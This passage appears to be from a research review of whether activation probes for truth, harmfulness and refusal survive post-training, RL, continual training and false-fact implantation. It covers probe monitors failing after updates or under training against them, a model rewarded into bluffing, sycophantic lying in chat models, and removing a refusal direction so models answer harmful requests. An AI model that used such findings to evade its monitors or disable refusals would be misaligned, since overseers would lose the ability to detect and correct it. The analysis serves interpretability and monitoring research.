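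The equal-noise formula predicted that the probes would keep 82–86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88–98%. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, they kept 88%, compared with a prediction of about 95%. One reason for these errors is that Tsatsos measured the rotation of the mean difference but classified with logistic regression, which usually finds a different direction.

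To check whether the harmfulness direction had turned unusually far, Tsatsos also built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation turned most of these by similar amounts, so it apparently changed the activations in general and had no special effect on the harmfulness direction.

The cut-off transferred less well to the distilled models. On a second collection of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming requests in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones, although their AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. Anyone who reuses a frozen probe as a detector should therefore reset its cut-off, even if its AUROC has hardly changed.

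### Factual statements in Llama and Mistral

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made all four measurements on factual statements. They used three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: the base model, the developer's instruction-tuned model, and a model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example conversations.

The researchers first made a patching map for each version, using pairs of statements that differed only in their subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." and "The city of Paris is in France." They patched each activation in turn from the true statement into the false one and averaged the effect on the answer over all pairs. The influential activations were at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. The table shows the correlation between each base model's map and the maps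 of its two post-trained versions.

| Statements | Llama, instruction-tuned | Llama, SFT | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Mistral, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| Negated cities | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.968 |
| Larger than | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| Smaller than | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Translations | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| Negated translations | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.986 | −0.078 |
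| Facts from the SFT data | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The one failure occurred because the SFT version of Mistral already favored the answer that patching was meant to produce, giving "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false negated translations. The last row covers facts that appeared in the fine-tuning data, to check whether training on a fact changes where it is stored. But for these statements Du and colleagues merged all tokens into three groups, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

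Maps made before and after post-training have been taken as evidence that it leaves the locations of stored knowledge almost unchanged. But the maps show which activations matter while the model judges a statement, and experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that this is a poor guide to where facts are stored.

### Does setting half the map to zero inflate the correlation?

Before computing the correlations, Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 equal bins. They set every value in the lower ten bins to 0 and gave the upper ten bins values from 0.1 to 1. A replacement whose value was 45% of the way from the map's lowest to its highest therefore counted as having no effect.

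This can hide a real change. Suppose a map has 100 cells, and the same ten cells have an effect of 1 in both versions. Another 20 cells have an effect of 0.4 in the base model only, and a different 20 have an effect of 0.4 in the post-trained model only. Setting the lower half of the range to zero raises the correlation between the maps from 0.68 to exactly 1. If the weaker effects were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the full maps would already correlate at 0.98, so the procedure would change little. The inflation therefore depends on how many moderate effects the maps contained and whether those effects differed between the two versions.

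The shared zeros can't explain the whole result, though. Suppose a tenth of the cells are nonzero in both maps, with values spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and unrelated between the maps. The shared zeros would still produce a correlation of 0.77. To reach 0.98, the nonzero cells would need to correlate at about 0.91. The strongest effects must therefore have stayed in nearly the same places. In several comparisons, the largest difference in a single cell reached 0.5, half the scale, but a boundary that moves by one layer could cause that.

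Some agreement between the maps is also inevitable. The two statements in a pair are identical before the subject, so replacing those activations does nothing in any model. In the last layer, only the final token can affect the next word. The comparison therefore needs a baseline, the correlation between unrelated models, which is missing. Du and colleagues could compute one from their maps for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, since both models have 32 layers and the city statements used the same token pattern in both. If these unrelated models correlated at 0.95, a correlation of 0.99 between versions of one model would be much less impressive.

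### Patching and probing across versions

Patching activations from the base model into the post-trained models almost always moved the answer towards "TRUE", as expected. Patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of knowledge and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

The result is useful, but they present it only as heat maps, without success rates. Another possible explanation for the failures is that post-training changed the activations in ways unrelated to knowledge, such as their scale or what they encode about the form of the upcoming reply, and that the base model responds badly to any such change. The control with the same false statement would help separate these explanations.

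Their probe results are clearer. They fitted mean-difference probes on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, using the last token of each statement at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of each post-trained model's own probe and of the base model's probe when both are applied to the post-trained model. It omits the SFT version of Mistral, which was at chance on these datasets.

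| Test set | Llama, instruction-tuned: own / base | Llama, SFT: own / base | Mistral, instruction-tuned: own / base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 / 95.9 | 84.5 / 85.3 | 95.9 / 95.8 |
| Translations | 95.2 / 98.9 | 98.5 / 98.9 | 84.1 / 88.8 |
| Inventors | 88.7 / 92.2 | 92.0 / 93.1 | 87.9 / 90.2 |
| Animals | 98.8 / 96.5 | 96.0 / 95.6 | 99.1 / 98.9 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2 / 95.1 | 94.9 / 97.0 | 79.9 / 84.2 |
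| Scientific facts | 82.5 / 80.9 | 77.6 / 77.7 | 76.1 / 76.3 |

The base probe was never more than 2.3 points behind the post-trained model's own probe, and it did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons. It could do better because both probes were tested on a topic they weren't trained on. The base probe's accuracy on city statements also rose from 81.1% in Llama's base model to 95.9% in the instruction-tuned model. Either post-training moved true and false statements further apart along the old direction, or it shifted their scores to fit the cut-off better. AUROC would distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

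Steering gave similar results. The base model's direction moved the post-trained models' answers 64–92% of the way from their original average to complete confidence in the opposite answer, at most 3 percentage points less than each model's own direction did. Du and colleagues did not test random directions for comparison, but the size of the effect and the match between versions make it unlikely that the answers changed just because steering disturbed the model in a general way.

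A more serious limitation is that these probe and steering tests left out the negated datasets. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the general truth direction overtakes the one that reverses under negation at about layer 12. A probe trained there on affirmative statements uses both directions. The results therefore show that some direction separating true from false affirmative statements survives post-training, but it may partly reflect whether the names in a statement belong together. Applying the same frozen probes to negated statements, at layer 12 and a few later layers, would show whether it does.

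### Refusal as a contrast

Frozen directions might always work across versions of a model, in which case the result for truth would mean little. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the steering test with refusal, which post-training is meant to change. They removed a refusal direction while the model processed harmful requests and added it while the model processed harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused.

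| Model | Harmful, unchanged | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

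The base direction had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. Results were mixed for Qwen and the SFT version of Llama. Removing the base direction from Qwen worked nearly as well as removing Qwen's own direction, and adding it to the SFT version of Llama made that model refuse most harmless requests.

The choice of token may explain part of the Llama result. Du and colleagues chose the most effective position separately for each version, which was the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last in the instruction-tuned one. Two directions from different tokens can differ even if post-training changed nothing. In Gemma, however, both directions came from the last token and the base direction still failed. Post-training seems to have replaced or substantially changed the refusal direction there, so the method can detect such a change.

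### Sycophantic lies move away from other falsehoods

The truth direction for simple statements can stay in place while its relation to other kinds of truth changes. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat versions of three Llama models. In each version, they trained new probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies.

These probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for sycophantic lying and for the other kinds of truth were also less similar in the chat versions, and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

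The data are correlational and have at least one other explanation. A model that switched to the expert user's answer may have been flattering the user, or it may have come to represent that answer as true. In the second case, a good truth probe should score the new answer as true, and its AUROC for detecting "lies" should fall. If chat models defer to experts in this way more than base models do, the result would be the same even if post-training didn't change how they represent dishonesty. Testing the models with expert users who favour an obviously wrong answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

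This finding is consistent with the one from Du and colleagues, who didn't compare factual errors with sycophantic ones. It means that a frozen probe can pass every test on city statements and still detect a chat model's falsehoods less well than the base model's.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes some models very little. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos tested checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos excluded these checkpoints from the main study because testing a probe on a barely changed model doesn't show whether the probe would still work after a larger change.

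*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger change in Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The probes separated mathematics problems from trivia questions. Probes fitted separately before and after training had an AUROC of 1.00, but the cosine between their directions averaged about 0.45. This difference is hard to interpret because a classifier that saw only the words reached 0.99, so many directions probably separate such different prompts, and fitting two probes can easily produce different ones. Nabi did not report how the old probe performed on the new model, which would have shown whether the rotation mattered.

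Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an OLMo-3-7B model through reinforcement learning on code and compared two kinds of probe on the task of recalling which job the prompt had assigned to a name. A probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714 in accuracy, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792.

Refitting the probe removes about half of the frozen probe's loss of 0.150, leaving 0.072. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating the remaining 0.072 as lost information and the recovered 0.078 as rotation, because a refitted probe measures only what one kind of classifier can learn from a limited number of examples. The noise around the old direction may also have grown, as in the earlier example where a frozen probe lost accuracy while both class means stayed where they were.

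Post-training can also make information easier for a probe to read. On the same task, the accuracy of refitted probes in OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed level through preference training and reinforcement learning. The model's own errors in 400 trials fell from 194 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning.

### Models that learn to bluff

A frozen probe can appear to fail when only its cut-off is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles that listed facts and rules and asked whether a goal followed from them. They rewarded the model for validly demonstrating that the goal did not follow, but also for claiming that it did follow without giving a valid proof. When the second reward was too large, the model learned to answer "derivable" to nearly every puzzle.

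A probe fitted before this training predicted the correct answer from the last token of the prompt with 99% accuracy. It was then applied unchanged to ten versions of the model that had collapsed into bluffing on puzzles of the same depth, and compared with refitted probes.

| Measurement in the ten bluffing models | Result |
|---|---|
| Frozen probe, accuracy at the old cut-off | 51–73% |
| Frozen probe, AUROC | 0.92–0.99 |
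| Refitted probe, accuracy | 98–99% |

The two kinds of puzzle still had clearly different scores on the frozen probe. Goals that did follow averaged between +22 and +27, while goals that did not follow averaged between +2 and +13. In models that stayed honest, goals that did not follow averaged between −9 and −18. The rise above the cut-off of 0 lowered the probe's accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the right answer.

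Bottman and Oblomkov take this as evidence that the bluffing models still represent the truth. The shift suggests that their probe may also have detected the model's upcoming reply. The original model usually answered correctly, so a probe for the correct answer would also have learned any trace of that reply. Once the model answers "derivable" every time, the reply's contribution to the score is the same for all puzzles. The scores for goals that don't follow then rise, but whatever part of the score reflects the correct answer still separates them from the scores for goals that do. Fitting the probe only on a set of puzzles where the original model's replies were independent of the correct answers would test this.

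### Which results concern factual truth

The studies differ in what their probes read, so they can't all count as evidence about facts.

| Study | What the probes read | Change to the model | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Truth of factual statements | Instruction tuning | 76–99% accuracy | 76–99% accuracy |
| Ying and colleagues | Four kinds of truth, tested on sycophantic lies | Base to chat | Not compared | AUROC 0.74 to 0.62 and 0.59 |
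| Tsatsos | Harmfulness of requests | Distillation or instruction tuning | AUROC 0.87–0.94 | AUROC 0.88–0.96 |
| Nabi | Mathematics or trivia | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Not compared | AUROC 1.00 |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | A job assigned in the prompt | Reinforcement learning on code | 0.864 to 0.714 accuracy | 0.864 to 0.792 accuracy |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Whether a goal follows from given rules | Reinforcement learning that rewards bluffing | AUROC 0.92–0.99 | 98–99% accuracy |

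Only the first row and part of the second are about factual truth. For simple affirmative statements in two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, there is good evidence that a factual truth direction survives instruction tuning. Neither study isolates reinforcement learning, so claims about its effect on factual directions currently rest on probes for other properties. None of these results covers models trained against the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a frozen probe can quickly become unreliable under such training.

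Ordinary updates can affect some probes much more than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that storing a model's weights at lower precision changed the median AUROC of frozen probes by less than 0.01. After fine-tuning, however, nearly half of the probe-layer combinations had a large drop, and these drops were concentrated in particular probes and layers. So a single successful transfer, or an average over many, is weak evidence that a given probe is still usable.

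### Making a frozen probe more durable

The type of probe also matters. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between models from different families, a harder test than moving them between versions of one model. They recorded both models' activations on 600 unlabelled sentences, found the rotation that best matched the two sets, and applied it to the probe.

On TruthfulQA, mean-difference probes moved to the new model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression. The probe that worked best on the original model did not work best on the new one. AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 for an LDA probe with strong shrinkage, but only from 0.87 to 0.82 for the mean difference. Probes that correct for covariance put weight on directions along which activations barely vary, and these directions seem less likely to match between models. For probes that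 predict sycophantic behaviour, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with the mean difference and from 0.82 to 0.62 with logistic regression, largely because the two models were sycophantic on different prompts.

The same rotation could help explain why a frozen probe fails after post-training. One would find the rotation that best aligns the two versions' activations on neutral sentences, apply it to the old probe, and test the probe again. If its score recovers, post-training has mostly rotated the whole activation space, as distillation seems to have done in the models Tsatsos studied. If the score stays low while a refitted probe does well, the truth signal has probably changed relative to the model's other representations.

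## Tracking facts through further training

Developers often continue training a model that has already been trained, for example to teach it about recent events or a specialist subject. Over several rounds of this continual training, the model can learn new facts, stop giving old ones, and learn false ones if the training documents contain them. A change in a probe's score means something different in each case, and the score can also change for reasons unrelated to facts.

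### How a model takes in new facts

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, trained four small models on made-up biographies of 50,000 people. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). Each person had a birth date, a city, a subject of study, a university and an employer, and appeared between 1 and 27 times. About a fifth had the names of real celebrities, and the rest had invented ones.

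At checkpoints during training, the researchers looked for the circuit that recalls these facts, meaning a set of connections between components that gives most of the full model's performance by itself. They estimated how much each connection affected the answer and kept the most important ones, 8,000 of 32,491 in GPT-2 Small. The circuits developed in two phases:

1. In the formation phase, the circuit changed quickly and a few connections came to dominate it.
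2. In the optimisation phase, the circuit changed much more slowly while recall kept improving.

The switch came around pass 7 of 25 through the data in GPT-2 Small and pass 4 of 15 in GPT-2 Medium. In the two larger models it came at the first pass, so there was little of the formation phase to observe.

During formation, the middle-to-deep layers of the GPT-2 models gained heads that attend to the subject and copy its attributes to the end of the prompt. The number of heads that attend to the relation, such as "works for", fell. Ou and colleagues conclude that circuits develop from deep to shallow, with the middle-to-deep layers first learning to extract attributes and the lower layers later learning to add more attributes to the subject's activation.

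The evidence is better for the first step than for the second. The researchers inferred the later enrichment because recall improved while the heads and connections stayed much the same. A linear map from the subject's activation to the person's employer, refitted at each checkpoint, would measure this enrichment directly. Some of the early change in the circuits may also be noise, because there is little basis for ranking connections in a model that can't yet recall the facts.

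The models learned new facts about celebrities faster than facts about invented people, and they recalled common facts better than rare ones. They don't seem to use a separate circuit for rare facts, since circuits found with rare facts worked about as well on common facts as circuits found with common facts. A low probe score on rare new facts may therefore mean that the model represents those people weakly, rather than storing the facts elsewhere.

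The invented biographies used by Ou and colleagues would suit a truth probe, though they did not fit one. A researcher could fit a probe at each checkpoint on facts the model could already recall before the further training, then test it on statements about the invented people. AUROC should start near 0.5, because the model has had no way to learn where an invented person works. A rise would show that the new facts had begun to produce the same truth signal as the old ones.

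Likelihood is a serious confound in this design because the training text contains the true statements and none of the false ones. Training on the sentence "Liora Driscoll works at Google" makes it more likely as well as "true" for the model. As with the city statements, testing on negated versions such as "Liora Driscoll does not work at Google" would help separate likelihood from truth.

### Facts that are gone and facts the model no longer expresses

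A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the fact, or may still encode it without expressing it. A similar ambiguity arises with skills. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a 48-layer Qwen model in seven rounds, each on word inflection in a different language, such as Navajo or Armenian. With one update method, the number of mathematics problems the model solved fell from 71 to 32 out of 128.

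The number of answers with no readable final result rose from 56 to 96 over the same period. All 32 readable answers after training were right, compared with 71 of 72 before. The model also gave the reference solutions a slightly higher probability after training. Much of the drop in correct answers therefore probably came from how the model wrote its answers. Some of the unreadable answers may still be from problems the model couldn't solve, since a model that is stuck may also fail to finish.

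For facts, a probe can help to separate the two possibilities. Suppose a model has stopped completing 100 facts that it used to know. The researcher takes a probe trained on other facts and checks, for each lost fact, whether a true statement scores above a matching false one. If the model still encodes a share s of the facts, and the probe ranks those correctly and guesses on the rest, then

share ranked correctly = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

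A result of 80 out of 100 gives s = 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.76. The estimate is too low if the probe makes mistakes on facts the model still encodes.

A second test is to retrain the model on half of the lost facts. If the other half also come back, the model can't have learned them from scratch.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a representation can outlast the behaviour it supports. Their main data come from an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols, giving a sequence of 16 tokens after four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on this grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only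 three of the six.

They tracked how often the model still wrote the deleted expansions. They also trained a linear probe to predict a hidden symbol from activations on sequences with permitted expansions, then tested it on sequences where that symbol had a deleted expansion. High accuracy means the model still represents the deleted expansion like the symbol's permitted expansions.

The share of deleted expansions in the model's output soon fell from half to almost zero. The probe's accuracy stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Between these two drops, the model could still use deleted expansions in its input to predict the next token almost as well as possible.

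Luo and colleagues explain the gap by two kinds of movement in the weights. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

steady movement: t = D/η

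random movement: t = (D/η)²

Halving the learning rate should double the number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour and quadruple the number needed to change the representation. Runs at three learning rates matched both predictions. This suggests that the training signal suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise slowly degrades the representation. Training for twice as many steps at half the learning rate should therefore give the same suppression but only half the progress towards losing the representation.

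Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, and the representations still decayed on the same schedule. In the other, they pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values during fine-tuning. This left the suppression unchanged but delayed the decay, or prevented it when the pull was strong enough.

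A falling probe score in this design doesn't prove that the information is gone. The probe was trained only on permitted expansions, so its accuracy would also fall if the model began to represent the deleted ones along a different direction. Refitting the probe with deleted expansions included would test this. Two other results point to a real loss. The model got worse at predicting from inputs that contained deleted expansions, and it lost most of its advantage in relearning them. In one run, a model retrained soon after suppression relearned three of the four grammar levels faster than a new network learned them, but by the last checkpoint this was true of only one level.

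The pattern also appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. In Qwen2.5-Coder models fine-tuned on particular formatting habits, the pattern appeared only in limited cases.

None of these experiments tests factual recall. A single fact affects far fewer inputs than a grammar rule or a language, so it may depend on fewer weights and could decay at a different rate. The closest evidence on facts comes from Ou and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies. They report that more than 60% of the connections in the circuit for the first set changed, and that mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the forgetting.

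They take this as a sign that circuits can be reactivated after the model seems to have forgotten. But training on the original biographies also teaches the model the old facts again, so ordinary relearning could explain the result. The 60% figure is also easy to misread, because their measure divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If 60% is 1 minus a similarity of 0.4, two circuits of 8,000 connections would share about 4,570, and only 43% of each circuit's connections would be absent from the other. Random circuits of this size would have a similarity of 0.14.

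### How far activations have moved

Representation drift is the change in a model's activations for the same input as training proceeds. Let x be an activation before training and x′ the activation for the same input afterwards. If r is the ratio of their lengths, ‖x′‖/‖x‖, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, then

‖x′ − x‖² / ‖x‖² = r² + 1 − 2rc = (r − 1)² + 2r(1 − c)

The left-hand side is the squared relative drift. On the right, the first term comes from the change in length and the second from the change in direction. For r = 1.02 and c = 0.9,

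(0.02)² + 2(1.02)(0.1) = 0.0004 + 0.2040 = 0.2044

The relative drift is the square root of this, or about 45%. A change in direction accounts for 99.8% of the squared drift, and a turn of 26° is enough to produce a drift of this size.

Wu used this formula to compare three ways of updating the Qwen model over the seven rounds. One changed only a lookup table of short word sequences inside the model. The other two used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. One LoRA method kept training the same matrices, while the other trained new ones each round and merged them into the weights. The results table compares the final model with the original on mathematics and code, which were not part of the training. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, just before the output matrix.

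| Update method | Text | Relative drift | Directional share | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Mathematics | 26.4% | 97.2% | 0.627 |
| | Code | 15.1% | 98.7% | 0.986 |
| Shared LoRA | Mathematics | 97.3% | 96.2% | 0.366 |
| | Code | 38.9% | 99.1% | 0.896 |
| Merged LoRA | Mathematics | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.127 |
| | Code | 35.0% | 97.9% | 0.913 |

More than 96% of the squared drift was directional in every case. Random drift would also be mostly directional, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random displacement is nearly perpendicular to the original activation and, unless it is large, hardly changes its length. A perpendicular displacement of 26.4%, for example, would be 98.3% directional. Only the largest drifts were clearly more directional than a perpendicular displacement of the same size. At 97.3%, such a displacement would be about 84% directional, whereas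 Wu measured 96.2%.

The size of the drift also doesn't determine what happens to a truth probe. If training adds the same vector to every activation, the drift can be huge while a frozen probe's AUROC stays the same. A tiny drift can destroy the signal. If activations have a length of 100 and the means for true and false statements are 3 apart, moving every activation by 1.5 towards the other class makes the means equal, with a relative drift of only 1.5%.

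### Why CKA can disagree with drift

The last column of the table gives centred kernel alignment, or CKA, a popular score for the similarity of two sets of activations. Put the activations for the same inputs in the rows of two matrices, X before training and Y after it, and subtract the mean of each column. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA compares how the inputs are arranged relative to one another. It equals 1 if training only rotates the whole arrangement or scales it evenly.

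On mathematics, shared LoRA moved the activations further than merged LoRA did (higher drift) but kept more of their arrangement (much higher CKA).

CKA is a poor guide to whether a frozen probe will still work, because the probe depends on the original directions and rotation doesn't change CKA. If training rotates all activations together so that the truth direction ends up perpendicular to the probe, CKA is 1 but the probe performs at chance. A high CKA doesn't guarantee that a refitted probe will work either, because the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 99 and 1, and only the second encodes truth. Erasing the second coordinate removes all information about truth but leaves CKA above 0.9999.

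### Measuring drift on the facts themselves

Drift on general text did not predict forgetting well in Wu's experiment. The lookup table caused the least drift on mathematics and code, but the model's loss on earlier languages rose by 0.305, about as much as with shared LoRA (0.300). Merged LoRA caused more general drift than the table, but the loss rose by only 0.157.

Forgetting was more closely related to drift on each language's own examples, measured from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned that language. The rank correlation was 0.85 across 18 combinations of language and method. Some of this may only reflect difficulty, since a hard language could both drift more and be forgotten more. In four of the six languages, the method with the least drift also had the least forgetting.

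A study of facts should likewise measure drift on statements of those facts, starting from the checkpoint where the model learned them. It should count only facts the model had learned. For example, the lookup-table model lost no accuracy on Northern Sami, but it had learned only 13 of 64 test words, compared with 32 for shared LoRA.

Changes between rounds can't be added up to get the total drift, because later rounds may undo earlier changes. With the lookup table, the final squared drift on mathematics was 15% of the sum of the squared changes in each round. Measuring total drift therefore requires comparing each checkpoint directly with the starting model.

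Wu trained each version only once, with the languages in one order, and the task was inflecting words rather than recalling facts. A smaller experiment on Llama-3-8B gave a similar correlation (0.71) between drift and forgetting.

### Implanting false facts

Implanting false facts gives researchers unusual control, because they know exactly what the model should have learned and can check whether it represents those facts as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible to absurd, one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

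| Kind of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected an offer from LIV Golf |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air |
| Blatant falsehood | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

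They compared three methods:

- Prompting left the weights alone. A language model wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most convincing one.
- Direct editing used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a feed-forward layer to link a subject to a new attribute.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, reports and textbook passages that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

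In the first probing test, the researchers trained an ordinary truth probe, a logistic regression at layer 35, on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about unrelated subjects. They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted fact, such as whether gravity follows an inverse square or an inverse cube law. The implant counted as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

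Prompting and synthetic documents passed this test for most facts, except the most blatant ones. Direct editing did poorly across the study, often changing one aspect of a fact but not the others.

Passing an ordinary probe test is weak evidence that a model has stored a false fact, because prompted models and models trained on documents both passed. Prompted models often gave up the false fact when another model argued against it, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was blatantly false. In the probe's training questions, the true answer is also the one the prompt calls for, so the probe may have learned to detect either. A system prompt that insists on a false fact changes which answer the prompt calls for without changing what the model has stored.

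A follow-up test partly separated the methods. When a system prompt told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, the rate at which the probe detected belief in the implanted facts fell more for prompting than for documents. The probes were also sensitive to format. On ordinary chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers, they favoured the false facts fairly often even in the original model, so their results in that format are hard to interpret.

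### A harder test for implanted facts

The second test asked whether a probe could separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge if its training data included other implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues call this adversarial probing. To save computation, they used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Train one model on synthetic documents for 20 false facts and 20 true ones.
2. Add 20 further facts that the documents do not cover, giving 60 subjects in all.
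3. Fit a linear probe at layer 15 to separate true from false statements on 59 of the subjects.
4. Test it on the remaining subject, and repeat for each one.

The 20 implanted true facts are an important control. Without them, the probe could identify the false facts by detecting that the model had recently been trained on synthetic documents about those subjects. The control makes that cue equally common among true and false facts.

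The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They failed on all the events that happened after the training data ended and on three of the five from before. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probes identified more of the earlier events but still none of the later ones. This suggests that the documents leave a detectable trace and that the control matters.

The test shows only that a direction learned from other subjects doesn't transfer to the facts that escaped. Slocum and colleagues describe these facts as linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. An activation in this model has 4,096 coordinates, so some direction can separate the true and false statements about almost any single fact. The result is unsurprising for the later events, since the model had no earlier knowledge for them to contradict.

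### Why blatant falsehoods remain distinguishable

The simplest explanation is that blatant falsehoods conflict with too much else that the model has learned. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer predicted how well the implant would work, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The old knowledge was evidently still available in some settings.

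The probes may also have detected how the documents presented the facts. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break a similar probe's direction into features. Some were associated with false statements, but others were associated with hypothetical scenarios or with things being normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text. The probe could therefore have detected that the model had read about a subject as something unexpected, even if the model did not represent the fact as false.

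The probe could also be relying on implausibility. The implanted true facts control for the use of synthetic documents, but not for implausibility unless they are as hard to believe as the false ones. A better comparison would be to implant surprising but true events from after the training data ends, described in the same tone as the false facts. If the probe also classified those as false, it would be detecting implausibility or tone.

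Labelling documents as false often failed to prevent the implant. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document that its contents were false, but this weakened the model's belief only in blatant falsehoods. Training on chats that included an instruction to pretend the facts were true did prevent the implant. These results concern the models' answers. Probing the same models would show whether a claim can acquire a truth signal even when every document containing it is labelled false.

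### Traces of the fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens.

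This average difference revealed what the fine-tuning was about. Adding it to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice made the model respond to a request for a clean joke by talking about high-growth stocks. A language model that could see results like this was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models.

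A constant shift of this kind can move a frozen truth probe's scores across its original threshold, so the probe's accuracy may fall after narrow fine-tuning even if what the model represents as true hasn't changed.

The danger is greater when a probe compares two models. Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to answer honestly and another to answer dishonestly, then train a probe to tell their activations apart. If fine-tuning shifts the copies' mean activations four standard deviations apart, the probe can reach an AUROC of Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998. It would score just as well on text unrelated to honesty, such as weather reports. One should expect near-perfect separation between two different fine-tunes, whether or not the model represents honesty.

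Three controls can expose this problem:

- Apply the probe to unrelated text. It should not be able to tell the models apart.
- Fine-tune two models to be honest, using different subjects or writing styles, and check that a probe for honesty gives them similar scores.
- Test the probe on honest and dishonest answers from the same model, where a constant shift can't separate them.

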